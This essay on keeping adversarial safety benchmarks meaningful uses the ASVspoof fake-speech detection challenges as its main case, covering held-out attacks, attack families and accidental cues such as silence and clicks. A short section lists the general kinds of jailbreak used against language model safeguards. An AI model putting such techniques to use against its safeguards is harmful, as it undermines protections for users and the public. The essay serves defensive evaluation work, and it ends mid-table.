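# How to keep adversarial safety benchmarks meaningful as attacks and defences evolve

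## Fake speech, jailbreaks and the problem of known attacks

An adversarial safety benchmark is a standard test of a defence against people who try to get past it. The organisers collect attacks, run them against each defence, usually alongside harmless inputs, and report how often the defence decides wrongly. Such tests exist for fingerprint and face recognition, fake-speech detectors and the safeguards on AI language models. In all of them, once defenders know the attacks, they can learn to stop those particular ones, which raises their scores even if the defence gets no better at stopping others.

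Fake-speech detection has a long public record of this problem because speech researchers have run a challenge series, ASVspoof, since 2015. Entrants to the first edition were given recordings from five attacks, each a program that produces speech in a chosen person's voice. The organisers then tested the detectors on those five attacks and five new ones. One entry, labelled System D, had an error rate of 0.003% on the five attacks it had trained on but 26.142% on one of the new attacks, according to Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), in *ASVspoof*. At the higher rate, a detector accepts about one in four fakes and rejects about one in four genuine speakers.

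System D averaged the results of seven small neural networks, each trained on a different analysis of the sound signal. All five attacks in its training data produced their sound with a vocoder, a program that generates a waveform from a compact description of pitch and spectrum. The attack that defeated System D came from MaryTTS, a free text-to-speech program that joins short pieces of real recordings and uses no vocoder. The most likely explanation is that System D had learnt to recognise vocoders, which was enough to tell fake speech from real speech in its training data.

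### Speaker verification and spoofing

Automatic speaker verification software decides from a recording whether a speaker is who they claim to be. For example, a bank customer enrols by giving a few samples of speech. When someone later calls and gives that customer's name, the software compares the caller's voice with the stored samples and accepts or refuses the caller. A voice is an awkward way to prove identity because a fraudster can collect samples of it in an ordinary conversation, as *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) points out.

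A spoofing attack is synthetic, converted or replayed speech meant to pass as a real person's voice. Replay is the crudest method. The attacker records the victim and plays the recording into the microphone, which requires a phone and a loudspeaker but no expertise. Text-to-speech programs turn typed text into speech in the victim's voice. Older ones join stored fragments of recordings, as MaryTTS does; later ones drive a vocoder with a statistical model, and since the late 2010s neural networks have generated the waveform directly. Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording of somebody else to the victim's but keeps the words. Some current cloning systems need only a few seconds of the victim's speech, and listeners can no longer tell the best results from real recordings, according to Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*.

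Human mimicry is a fourth method, but the ASVspoof challenges have left it out. No large collection of impersonated speech existed when Sahidullah and colleagues surveyed the field. A mimic's speech is also natural human speech, so it has no trace of a loudspeaker or a synthesis program for a detector to find.

To guard against spoofing, engineers usually put a second piece of software beside the verification system. This spoofing detector (the speech literature calls it a countermeasure) ignores the question of who is speaking. It judges only whether the recording is bona fide speech, meaning genuine human speech, or a spoof. Its output is a single number for each recording, and a higher number means that the recording is more likely to be bona fide. In one classic design the developer fits two statistical models, one to genuine speech and one to spoofed speech, and computes

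score = log p(X | genuine model) − log p(X | spoof model)

where X stands for the acoustic measurements taken from the recording. The score is positive when the genuine model fits better. Whoever runs the detector sets a threshold and accepts the recordings that score above it.

The formula also shows why new attacks are a problem. The spoof model describes the spoofed speech that the developer had available. A recording made by an unfamiliar method may fit that model badly, and if it fits the genuine model even slightly better, the detector accepts it.

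### The equal error rate

A detector can make two mistakes. It can accept a spoof (a false acceptance) or reject a genuine speaker (a false rejection). ASVspoof papers call the first a "false alarm" and the second a "miss", which is the reverse of what readers from other fields tend to expect. For a threshold θ,

false acceptance rate = spoofed recordings scoring above θ ÷ all spoofed recordings

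false rejection rate = genuine recordings scoring at or below θ ÷ all genuine recordings

Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at which the two rates are equal.

Suppose a detector gives five genuine recordings the scores 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30, and five spoofs the scores 50, 40, 20, 10 and 5. With the threshold at 25, it accepts every genuine speaker but also two of the five spoofs. At 55, it rejects every spoof but also one genuine speaker. At 45, it accepts one spoof in five and rejects one genuine speaker in five, so its EER is 20%. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and one whose scores carry no information has an EER of about 50%. After the test, the organisers use the correct answers to find the threshold at which the two error rates are equal, but a bank has to choose its threshold beforehand.

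The same measure works for speaker verification itself, with impostors in place of spoofs, and it shows why detectors are needed. In *ASVspoof 2015*, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) measured an EER of 0.42% for a good verification system of the time on clean recordings. The weakest of their ten spoofing attacks raised it to 0.87%, and MaryTTS raised it to 45.79%, which is close to guessing.

### How the ASVspoof series began and grew

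Before 2015 a team working on spoofing detection typically made its own fake speech, built a detector and reported how well it did. Teams had little choice, because in 2013 the field had no standard data sets, test procedures or metrics, as Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) recalled in a newsletter for speech researchers. But the practice made one team's results nearly impossible to compare with another's. It also gave every team advance knowledge of the attack, which no bank would have, and most detectors of the period were trained on the output of the same method they were supposed to catch. The organisers of the first challenge wrote that such experiments at best exaggerated how well detectors worked and at worst hid the scale of the problem.

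To fix this, the organisers divided the work. Specialists in speech synthesis and voice conversion contributed the attacks, other teams built the detectors, and the organisers kept the answers and did the scoring. The test also included held-out attacks, which the organisers withheld from the teams building and tuning detectors. Twenty-eight teams from 16 countries asked for the 2015 data, and 16 of the teams submitted entries in time.

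Four more editions have followed.

| Edition | Kinds of attack | Source of genuine speech | Number of attack algorithms | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion | VCTK studio recordings, 106 speakers | 10, of which 5 held out | First shared data, rules and metric |
| 2017 | Replay | RedDots phone recordings by volunteers, 42 speakers | No synthesis; 123 combinations of room, playback device and recorder | Replay attacks in varied real settings |
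| 2019 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, simulated replay | VCTK, 107 speakers | 17 distinct synthesis and conversion systems, of which 11 held out; 9 types of replay in 27 simulated environments | All three kinds in one edition; neural speech synthesis; a metric for the combined effect on speaker verification |
| 2021 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion, replay in real rooms | VCTK, plus 26 speakers from two voice conversion challenges | 6 for training, reused from 2019; more than 100 in the deepfake test | Telephone and compression effects; a separate task on deepfakes posted online |
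| 2024 (ASVspoof 5) | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, adversarial attacks | LibriVox audiobooks, about 2,000 speakers | 32: 8 for training, 8 for development, 16 for the test | Speech recorded at home; attacks tuned against stand-in detectors |

For much of this history, organisers have had to trade realism against control. The 2015 organisers listed the lack of replay, background noise and channel effects as limitations. For the next edition, volunteers around the world supplied speech recorded on their own Android phones, and contributors replayed it through many kinds of equipment. In *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*, Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues found it hard to say what had made a given recording difficult, because the devices, the rooms and the speakers' vocal effort all varied at once. The 2019 organisers therefore simulated replay on a computer, where they could change one factor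 at a time, as Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) describe in *ASVspoof 2019*.

In 2021 the organisers went back to real rooms. Under their evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), they also sent the synthetic speech through telephone and internet-call networks and added the deepfake task, in which there is no speaker verification system to protect. They supplied no new training data, so entrants in the telephone task had to work from the 2019 recordings, although the organisers had applied six speech codecs, the compression schemes that phone networks use, to the test set (*Amplifying Artifacts with Speech Enhancement in Voice Anti-spoofing*, 2025). Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, called the results "extremely encouraging". The longer analysis by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, confirmed that detectors coped with the telephone effects, but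 found that replay detectors struggled with the difference between simulated and real rooms and that deepfake detectors did not generalise from one source of speech to another.

The fifth edition stopped using studio speech, partly for realism. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *ASVspoof 5*, also wanted new material to reduce the accidental differences between genuine and fake recordings that a detector could exploit in earlier sets. This edition was the first to include adversarial attacks, which here means spoofed recordings passed through a filter computed to mislead the detector, the verification system or both.

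The test sets have also grown, though size can mislead. *Spooftral* (2026) counts 63,882 spoofed recordings in the main test set in 2019 and 542,086 in 2024. The 2015 test already had 184,000, but they came from ten programs. Only five of those programs were unfamiliar to the detectors, so that edition shows how a detector handles five unfamiliar attacks, however many recordings each program produced.

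The problem seen in 2015 has returned. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 took two detector designs that had done well on earlier editions, AASIST and RawNet2, and trained them afresh on the new training set. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports that they had EERs of 29% and 36% on the test. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to rougher recordings and stronger attacks. Another possible reason is that contributors tuned their attacks against stand-in detectors that included these same two designs.

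MaryTTS was also reused. It was a held-out attack in 2015, its method was part of the training data in 2019, and the organisers held it out again in 2024. Among entrants who could use only the challenge's own training data, it was the hardest attack to detect, ahead of much newer voice-cloning systems. Among those who could build on large neural networks pre-trained on outside speech, it was one of the easiest. An attack's age is evidently a poor guide to its difficulty, which depends on what the detector was trained on.

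### Jailbreaks

Developers of language models, such as those behind AI chatbots, try to stop the models from giving certain kinds of help, for instance with making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker may put the request in a story, write it in code, spread it over several innocent-looking messages or add a string of characters that an automated search has found to work. A jailbreak defence is any measure against this, such as training the model to refuse or adding a filter that checks the request or the answer.

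The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the outcome the defence should prevent. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 50 of them yield the forbidden help, the rate is 5%. The rate can be much higher when counted per request instead of per attempt. If the 1,000 attempts were ten tries at each of 100 harmful requests, and the 50 successes fell on 50 different requests, an attacker who made all ten tries would have succeeded on half of the requests.

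The two fields correspond fairly well. A spoofed recording is the equivalent of a jailbreak, the spoofing detector of the model's safeguards, and bona fide speech of a harmless request. Accepting a spoofed recording corresponds to a successful jailbreak, and turning away a genuine caller corresponds to refusing a harmless request. The usual scores differ, however, because the EER reflects both errors while the attack success rate reflects only the first, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect 0%. The fields also differ in what counts as an attack, since a cloned voice is fake however the listener responds, but a jailbreak counts as one only if the model gives the forbidden help.

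### Four questions a score might answer

A defence can be good in at least four senses, and a benchmark that measures one of them may provide almost no information about another.

1. How well does the defence stop known attacks? The test uses fresh material from attacks that the defenders already had: new speakers put through the same synthesis program, or new harmful requests in a jailbreak template that the developers trained against.

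2. How well does it stop new examples of a known family? An attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism, so that learning to stop one helps to stop the others. Four of the five held-out attacks in 2015 were voice conversion programs that used the same vocoder as most of the training attacks. System D's average EER on those four was 0.003%, exactly its figure for the attacks it knew.

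3. How well does it stop new families? For System D that was MaryTTS, and 26.142%. A comparable case for a language model would be a defence trained on role-play jailbreaks that meets its first request written in cipher.

4. How well does it hold up against an attacker who studies it? An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or adjusts against the particular defence under test, by probing it and keeping what works. ASVspoof 5 went part of the way. Contributors could query the organisers' stand-in detectors and improve their fakes accordingly, but they never had the entrants' own detectors to work on.

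The 2015 edition covered the first three questions but ranked systems by their average result. System D averaged 2.617% over all ten attacks and came fourth out of sixteen. Nine of its results were near zero and one was 26%, so its average depended heavily on which attacks the organisers happened to include. Had they added ten more vocoder attacks of the sort System D handled well, its average would have dropped to about 1.3% with no change in the detector. Neither average would matter to a fraudster, since attackers are likely to concentrate on whatever works best, as Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues observed of their own results. The most effective attack against System D used a free program that anyone could download.

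## Choosing which attacks to hold out

A held-out attack tests a defence only to the extent that it differs from attacks the defenders have already seen. Its name and publication date are a poor guide to how different it is. Developers build speech-synthesis programs from interchangeable parts, so a program with a new name may share most of its parts with an old one.

### Degrees of novelty

Most current text-to-speech programs have four parts. A text encoder works out the pronunciation of the words, and a speaker encoder condenses a sample of the victim's voice into a list of numbers. An acoustic decoder combines the two into a description of the sound, which a vocoder turns into a waveform. Voice conversion programs have much the same parts. Wang and colleagues list the parts of every attack in ASVspoof 5, numbered A01 to A32. Their list shows that attacks called "new" can vary widely in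 how much of them is new.

The least novel test material has new sentences and new voices but comes from a program already used to make the training set. The ASVspoof 5 organisers made 226,000 such recordings with the training set's eight programs to develop their stand-in detectors. A detector that fails on such material has probably learnt particular voices or sentences.

At the next level of difference, only one part of the attack changes. A21 is A09 with its HiFi-GAN vocoder replaced by BigVGAN, which derives from HiFi-GAN. A26 is A16 with a different treatment of noise. Its contributor cleaned the training recordings, then added the background noise from each source recording to the converted speech.

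An attack with a new architecture differs more from the training attacks. A29 is XTTS, a public voice-cloning program whose text encoder follows the design of the language model GPT-2. No training attack had a similar encoder, although A29 again uses the HiFi-GAN vocoder. Finally, an attack can produce speech by an entirely different method. A19 is MaryTTS, which joins pieces of the victim's real recordings, whereas all eight training attacks generate the waveform with a neural network.

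It would be convenient if attacks became harder to detect in that order, but they do not. The organisers published results for each attack from their two baseline detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST. Three attacks in the development set have a close variant in the test set:

| Attack and variant | What changed | RawNet2 EER | AASIST EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A09, A21 | HiFi-GAN vocoder replaced with BigVGAN | 16.79%, 17.27% | 7.14%, 6.63% |
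| A10, A22 | HiFi-GAN vocoder replaced with BigVGAN | 16.95%, 18.72% | 7.15%, 8.05% |
| A16, A26 | Cleaned training data, background noise added | 33.34%, 36.31% | 19.31%, 20.03% |

The figures for the variants come from uncompressed test recordings, since the development set had no audio compression. The comparison is approximate because the two sets have different speakers, but neither detector's EER changed by more than three percentage points on any variant. XTTS, which has a new architecture, was the easiest attack to detect in the uncompressed test, with EERs of 5.88% and 1.19% for the two detectors. The EERs for MaryTTS were 66.46% and 62.60%.

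The table shows that the variant in each pair gave these detectors almost the same problem as the original attack. Holding out A21 from defenders who already have A09 might therefore add very little to the test. However, the detectors had not trained on either attack in any pair, so the table doesn't show how much training on an attack would help against its variant.

### The 2015 results, attack by attack

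The 2015 edition gives more direct evidence, because its detectors had trained on close relatives of most of the held-out attacks. The organisers labelled the ten attacks S1 to S10 and gave entrants the first five. Wu and colleagues say they chose those five because a non-expert could easily build or download them. The held-out five were generally more sophisticated.

Sorting the attacks by how they generate sound gives quite a different division. Eight of the ten used the same vocoder, STRAIGHT. S5 used another vocoder, and S10, MaryTTS, used none. Some of the attacks were even more alike. S3 and S4 were the same program given 20 and 40 sentences of the victim's speech, respectively, and S6 and S7 differed mainly in how they encoded the spectrum.

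System A, the entry that did best on the held-out attacks, had an average EER of 0.408% on the known attacks and 2.013% on the held-out ones. This roughly fivefold increase came entirely from one attack, S10, on which its EER was 8.490%, and not from novelty in general. On the other held-out attacks, S6 to S9, its average EER was 0.394%, slightly better than on the attacks it had trained on.

An entry from CRIM, a research institute in Montreal, makes the arithmetic plainer still. Alam, Kenny and colleagues, in *Development of CRIM System for the Automatic Speaker Verification Spoofing and Countermeasures*, reported an average EER of 0.041% on the known attacks, 5.347% on the unknown ones and 2.69% overall. Their EERs on the five unknown attacks were 0.0932%, 0.0108%, 0.2362%, 0.0000% and, for S10, 26.3926%. So

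unknown average = (0.0932 + 0.0108 + 0.2362 + 0.0000 + 26.3926) ÷ 5 = 5.347%

overall average = (5 × 0.041 + 5 × 5.347) ÷ 10 = 2.694%

S10 (MaryTTS) contributes 2.639 points (26.3926 ÷ 10) to the overall average of 2.69%, or 98% of it. The other nine attacks average 0.0604%. For each attack, the detector either caught nearly everything or missed about a quarter, so no attack had an error rate near 2.69% or 5.347%. Counting the nine vocoder attacks as one family and MaryTTS as another would have given an average of 13.2%.

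Alam and colleagues themselves put the difference down to vocoders, which is the likely explanation for System D as well.

The four variants, S6 to S9, did show that System L had problems even without MaryTTS, since its average EER rose from 0.412% on the known attacks to 7.310% on these four. But nearly all the difference between the eleven entries ranked above it came from S10, where their EERs ranged from 8.49% to 43.6%. Their averages on S6 to S9 never exceeded 0.839%.

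Wu and colleagues cite a later detector, with a different frequency analysis and a simple statistical classifier, that had an error rate of 1.065% on S10. Another later detector had error rates of 0.012% on the known attacks and 51.11% on S10. The first result shows that S10 was detectable in principle, but it is weaker evidence about unseen attacks because researchers already knew from the published results which attack to work on.

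### How later editions divided their attacks

| Edition | Training attacks | Development attacks | Test attacks | Overlap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | The same 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2019, synthesis and conversion | 6 | The same 6 | 13 | 2 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 8 | 8 others | 16 others | None |

In 2019 the two repeated attacks were A16, which used the same MaryTTS method as the training attack A04, and A19, which used the same voice conversion method as A06. (Attack numbers restart in each edition, so this is not the A19 of ASVspoof 5.) According to Wang and colleagues, the organisers rebuilt A16 and A19 with recordings of the test speakers. The other eleven attacks were different programs, though some shared parts with the training attacks.

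*ASVspoof 2019*, the paper by Nautsch, Wang and colleagues on the challenge results, used those shared parts to sort the 2019 test attacks into three groups. Known attacks used the same algorithm as a training attack. Varied attacks shared either the acoustic model or the waveform generator with a training attack, and wholly unknown attacks shared neither. The five leading entries did about as well on the wholly unknown attacks as on the known ones, or better, although one would expect the error to rise from group to group. Their results on the varied attacks were inconsistent.

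Most of that spread came from one varied attack, A17. The 2019 edition scored detectors by combining their errors with those of the speaker verification system. A detector that adds nothing scores 1, and a perfect one would have scored 0.42 against A17. The five leading entries scored 0.44, 0.78, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.85. A17 resembles the training attack A05 in that both use the same type of network to convert the voice, but A05 generates its output with a vocoder, while A17 filters the source speaker's recording.

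Nautsch and colleagues suggest that the wholly unknown attacks may have left traces much like those of the known ones, or that A17 may be peculiar. If A17 is peculiar, they add, knowing part of an attack may not help a defender much, and a slight change might get past a detector. Because one attack accounts for most of the effect, the results don't show that variants are generally harder to detect than new families. They do show that the number of changed parts is a poor measure of novelty. In the ASVspoof 5 pairs, a new vocoder made hardly any difference, whereas in A17 one new part defeated four of the five best entries much of the time.

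ASVspoof 5 went further than the 2019 challenge by using different attacks in its training, development and evaluation sets. The main benefit was that every team could see before submitting how its detector handled unfamiliar attacks. In 2015 and 2019, the development attacks were the same as the training attacks, so a team could tune its detector to near perfection on them without finding out whether it would miss new ones. T60, which came third in 2019, tested for this by withholding two attacks from training and using them to decide when to stop training.

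The drawback of the new arrangement is that the test no longer contains any known attacks. AASIST's EER rose from 17.83% on the development set to 25.28% on the uncompressed part of the test. To tell how much of either figure is due to the attacks being new, one would want AASIST's EER on the training attacks with the same test speakers, but the test has no such recordings.

"None shared" is also true only of whole programs. Nine of the 16 test attacks are modified versions of a development attack or use the same basic design:

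- A21, A22 and A26 are the variants in the earlier table.
- A28 is another version of the voice-cloning program YourTTS, which is also behind A14.
- MaryTTS is a more sophisticated relative of A12, a simple program that joins recorded speech sounds.
- A20, A23, A27 and A31 are development attacks, or variants of them, with an adversarial filter added.

Under the stricter rules, teams could use the development attacks only for validation, so this did not reveal the test answers. But a team that used its development results to choose between designs was also partly selecting for performance on the test.

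### The MaryTTS result in ASVspoof 5

MaryTTS was the hardest attack to detect when training data was restricted, but one of the easiest when detectors used pre-trained speech models. With pre-trained models, the hardest attack was A28, the YourTTS program. Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven results under restricted training to detectors overfitting to the traits of particular spoofing families.

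They do not say which traits, but these may be traces of HiFi-GAN, the vocoder used in all eight training attacks. A detector could have learnt to recognise those traces and treat everything else as genuine, much as the 2015 detectors seem to have done with STRAIGHT. This explanation is an inference, but the published baseline results allow a rough test of it.

An equal error rate (EER) above 50% means that a detector tends to give fakes higher scores than genuine speech. Both baselines had EERs above 50% on MaryTTS and about 79% on A12. They evidently scored recordings made from fragments of real speech as more genuine than whole genuine recordings.

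However, if HiFi-GAN itself had been the cue, attacks with other neural vocoders should also have evaded detection. The next table shows average EERs for the attacks without adversarial filters, again using uncompressed recordings.

| How the attack generates sound | Attacks | RawNet2, mean EER | AASIST, mean EER | AASIST, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | A09, A10, A14, A16, A17, A24, A25, A26, A28, A29 | 21.4% | 10.1% | 1.2% to 23.2% |
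| Other neural vocoders | A11, A13, A15, A21, A22 | 23.1% | 9.4% | 4.8% to 14.4% |
| Joined recordings | A12, A19 (MaryTTS) | 72.7% | 70.8% | 62.6% to 78.9% |

The narrow explanation fails, because AASIST did slightly better on the five attacks with other neural vocoders than on the attacks with HiFi-GAN. Two of the five use BigVGAN, which is closely related to HiFi-GAN, but without them the mean error rate is still only 10.7%. Error rates also vary much more within the HiFi-GAN group than between the two groups, so other parts of the programs must matter a good deal.

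A broader version of this explanation is still possible. The baselines may have learnt marks that many neural vocoders leave and joined recordings lack. Only two attacks support this, and they share other traits, such as drawing on a small stock of speech sounds. An organiser could test it by training the same detector twice, once on the present eight attacks and once with a program like A12 replacing one of them. If the second run had a much lower EER on MaryTTS, the likely cause of the first run's higher EER would be the absence of that mechanism from its training data.

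Pre-trained models may have helped so much because their training on very large amounts of real speech makes an unnatural join between two fragments stand out. A measurement that the organisers made for another purpose gives some support for this. Wang and colleagues ran a program that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of a recording. It uses wav2vec 2.0, one of the pre-trained models popular with entrants, and was not built to detect fakes. On uncompressed recordings, its ratings alone separated MaryTTS from genuine speech with an EER of 3.34%, compared with 62.60% for AASIST. For A28, their EER was 39.76%. Entrants who used pre-trained models also found MaryTTS easy to detect and A28 hard.

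Some of those entrants may also have trained on examples of MaryTTS, since they could add outside training data and the 2019 training set contained such examples. Whether an attack is held out depends on everything the defender has trained on, including outside data.

### At random, by date or by mechanism

The simplest policy is to collect attacks and hold out a random half. This gives a fair estimate of how well defences will do against future attacks that resemble the collection and occur in the same proportions, but it works poorly when most of the collected attacks work the same way. A random half of the 2015 attacks would have had an even chance of including MaryTTS. Without it, the held-out attacks would all have used vocoders, and CRIM's EER was below 0.25% on every vocoder attack. Two organisers following this policy could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the field.

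Random selection also separates closely related attacks. A01, A02 and A03 in ASVspoof 5 are the same program with three different speaker encoders. If the organisers had randomly divided all 32 attacks into two halves, there would have been about a 23% chance of all three landing in the same half. Otherwise, defenders could have trained on at least one of the three and would have been tested on at least one other.

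Holding out attacks by date is closer to real use, where a detector trained this year must handle programs released next year. It suits an organisation that wants to know how often to retrain. But a later program may be a small revision of an earlier one, as with BigVGAN. A split by date also puts every older method in the training set, so it would never have revealed the weakness to MaryTTS, which was in the 2015 challenge, years before HiFi-GAN. The 2015 policy of holding out the more sophisticated attacks has a similar flaw, because the attack that mattered was free software that used an old method.

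Holding out a whole mechanism is the most informative choice for anyone who wants to know about new families of attack. The results for MaryTTS under restricted training are more useful as a stand-in for the next method that leaves none of the familiar traces than as a forecast of fraud with MaryTTS itself. As a forecast, they make detectors look worse than they need be, because MaryTTS is free to download and a competent bank would include it in its training data.

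A more serious difficulty is that there may be few mechanisms to choose from. If a held-out family contains only one program, the result could reflect a quirk of that program, as may have happened with A17 in 2019, so each held-out family should contain at least two independently built programs. The organiser's choice of family can also make a particular type of detector look better or worse than it is. If organisers can retrain the detectors themselves, they can hold out each family in turn and report all the results, though this multiplies the computation needed by the number of families.

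Most benchmarks should probably hold out complete attack families and add two smaller groups, one of known attacks with new speakers and one of close variants of known attacks. The known attacks with new speakers provide the reference point that ASVspoof 5 lacks, and the close variants expose detectors like System L. Organisers should report the three results separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many attacks they put in each group. Release dates are worth recording for later analysis but should not determine the split.

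### Drawing and checking the boundaries

Choosing which attacks to hold out depends on knowing which attacks belong to the same family. Attacks are in the same family if learning to stop one helps to stop the others. An organiser can measure this before releasing any data.

1. List the parts of each attack, including its source code, its training data and any processing afterwards. For a jailbreak the list might include the template, any encoding and the search method that found it. Then group the attacks provisionally by the part that seems most likely to leave a trace. In speech this is usually the waveform generator, but A17 and the wide spread among the HiFi-GAN attacks are reasons to try other groupings as well.

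2. Train a detector on genuine speech and one provisional family, then test it on each of the others. Use new speakers throughout, and keep the amount of training data the same for every family. For families A and B, calculate

   transfer loss from A to B = EER on B after training on A − EER on B after training on B

Suppose a detector trained on B has an EER of 2% on new recordings from B. If a detector trained on A has an EER of 3% on the same recordings, only one percentage point worse, A and B probably belong in the same group, but they probably don't if its EER is 30%.

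3. Repeat the test in the other direction. A detector trained on a varied family may cope with a simple one, while the reverse fails. If transfer works in even one direction, it is safer to keep both families on the same side of the split.

4. Use several detectors that work differently. Alam and colleagues ran a small experiment of this type on the 2015 development data. They trained on S1 alone, tested on S1 to S5 together, and compared seven ways of analysing the sound. The EER was 0.735% with the best, between 4% and 6.4% with five others, and 22.23% with the worst. To the best detector the five attacks looked almost like one family, and to the worst they plainly did not. A boundary that appears with only one detector may say more about that detector than about the attacks. Their experiment also pooled the five attacks, which hides where the errors fell, so an organiser should calculate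 each pair separately.

5. Train on every family except one and test on the missing one, then compare the result with a detector trained on all of them. Tests on pairs can exaggerate novelty, because a detector that has seen several families may pick up something common to them all. The families with the largest remaining difference are the best candidates for the held-out set. Put at least one of the others in the development set, so that teams get a warning without seeing the test families.

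A map of acoustic similarity can help with the provisional grouping but cannot replace the training tests. Wang and colleagues mapped the ASVspoof 5 attacks using the output of a speaker verification system. A21 was noticeably further from A09 than A10 was, which suggested that the vocoder mattered more than the method of predicting pitch and rhythm. Yet the baselines had nearly the same equal error rate (EER) on A09 and A21. Similar EERs do not prove that two attacks are related either, since a detector can miss both equally often for different reasons.

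A detector can also transfer well between attack families by accident. If two unrelated programs both set the loudest point of every recording to the same level, a detector can learn that level from one and use it to catch the other. Before merging two families, the organiser should equalise volume, length and silence across genuine and fake recordings and run the training tests again.

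## Finding and removing cues that give the attacks away by accident

A shortcut cue is a feature that separates attacks from genuine inputs in one dataset but is unrelated to what makes them attacks. One example is a peak volume shared by several speech-synthesis programs. Wang and colleagues point out that a detector that relied on this cue would do well on any test made with those programs, but would probably fail as soon as somebody changed the volume setting.

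The silence at the start and end of a recording can have the same effect. A person reading a sentence in a studio usually pauses before and after it, but text-to-speech programs usually don't, because their developers cut those pauses out of the training recordings. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), one of the main lessons of spoofing research is that machine learning will exploit flaws like these, which makes test results look too good.

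### Clicks, tones and digital silence in the 2017 data

Some of the genuine phone recordings in the 2017 replay edition contained runs of samples that were exactly zero. Replaying such a recording through a loudspeaker and re-recording it turns the zeros into faint noise, so a run of zeros was a sure sign of a genuine recording. Researchers in Brazil, Switzerland and the UK told the organisers about the problem after the challenge, and the organisers released corrected data in February 2018, described in *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0* (Delgado, Todisco and colleagues). The organisers' baseline detector had an EER of 24.8% on the original data and 23.4% on the corrected data, so it had not benefited from the flaw. Other detectors may have benefited a great deal, and *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems* (Chettri, Benetos and Sturm, 2020) mentions one with an EER of 0% on the original data.

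The corrected data had problems too. Chettri and colleagues inspected every training and development recording by ear and on screen, and found several differences in how the recordings began:

| Start of the recording | Genuine training recordings | Spoofed training recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No speech in the first 300 milliseconds | 60.5% | 31.3% |
| A click | 36.4% | 2.5% |
| More than 10 milliseconds of digital silence | 19.1% | None |
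| A telephone keypad tone | None | 45.6% |

The tones were left over from the way contributors made the replays. They had joined many genuine recordings into one long file with a tone at each boundary, recorded the file as it played, and cut the new recording apart at the tones.

To find out which cues mattered, Chettri and colleagues removed them from recordings that five detectors had classified correctly. Removing the tones changed at most 2.2% of decisions, although a tone was the most obvious giveaway in the data. Removing the clicks had more effect, causing the best of the five detectors, a neural network modelled on the winning 2017 entry, to reject 118 of 513 genuine test recordings that it had previously accepted.

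They also added a cue, a click from a genuine training recording, to the start of each spoof. The same network then accepted 4,909 of the 10,722 test spoofs it had previously caught. An attacker who knew about the click could therefore have got nearly half of those spoofs past this detector by copying a tenth of a second of sound. Part of the effect may be specific to this network's design, which repeats short recordings, including the click, to fill four seconds.

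### Silence in the 2019 data

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) trained a small neural network using only the length of the silence before the speech in each recording. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.12% on the 2019 test set. On the development set, where fewer of the attacks had telltale silences, the EER was 31.09%, so a team checking only that set would have underestimated the problem.

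Müller and colleagues then tested ordinary detectors. One network's EER rose from 7.35% on the original test recordings to 35.32% after they trimmed the silence from both ends. This could have been because the network was not trained on trimmed recordings, so they also trained and tested three networks on trimmed recordings. The EERs were between 26% and 28%, compared with 6% to 8% when the training and test recordings both kept the silence. A lack of training on trimmed recordings therefore cannot explain most of the increase. But trimming removes the sound of the silence as well as its length, so these results do not show which of the two the networks had used.

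### The hidden subsets of 2021

The 2021 organisers tested their entrants for this without telling them. They picked recordings at random, ran a program that detects speech by its energy, and deleted everything it marked as non-speech, along with fragments of speech shorter than 50 milliseconds. They mixed the edited recordings into the test data for all three tasks. Entrants scored these recordings like any others, but the organisers excluded the recordings from the rankings.

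In the telephone and deepfake tasks, the leading entries had EERs below 10% on comparable recordings with silence and above 20% on the hidden subsets, according to *ASVspoof 2021*. The organisers also ran their four baseline detectors on versions with only some of the silence removed. These are the EERs for the telephone task:

| Baseline | Silence kept | Removed between words | Removed at both ends | All removed |
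|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, CQCC features | 15.62% | 14.84% | 34.48% | 34.39% |
| Statistical model, LFCC features | 19.30% | 19.17% | 33.68% | 33.57% |
| Neural network, LFCC features | 9.26% | 8.82% | 34.02% | 35.10% |
| RawNet2 | 9.50% | 7.80% | 35.00% | 37.97% |

CQCC and LFCC are two ways of summarising the frequencies in a sound. Nearly all the damage came from removing the silence at the two ends. Removing the pauses between words also shortens a recording and leaves abrupt joins, but it slightly lowered every baseline's EER, so the editing itself probably did not cause the damage. Removing the silence also changed the detectors' ranking, moving RawNet2 from well ahead of both statistical models to behind both.

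Removing the silence from recordings made text-to-speech attacks much harder to detect, but voice conversion attacks only somewhat harder. The genuine studio recordings had long silences at the start and end. Voice conversion keeps the timing of its source recording, including the silences. The text-to-speech programs didn't produce these silences, so a detector could catch their attacks by the length of the silence alone.

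Researchers still use the hidden subsets as a test without this shortcut, for instance in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026). The size of the gap depends heavily on the training data. Wang and Yamagishi (2023) found this in *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure* when they trained one detector design either on the fakes in the official 2019 training set or on fakes made by passing genuine 2019 recordings through neural vocoders, which should leave the length of the silences almost unchanged.

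| Fakes used in training | 2019 test | 2019 test, ends trimmed | 2021 telephone test | 2021 hidden subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 2019 attacks | 0.22% | 7.37% | 2.69% | 15.56% |
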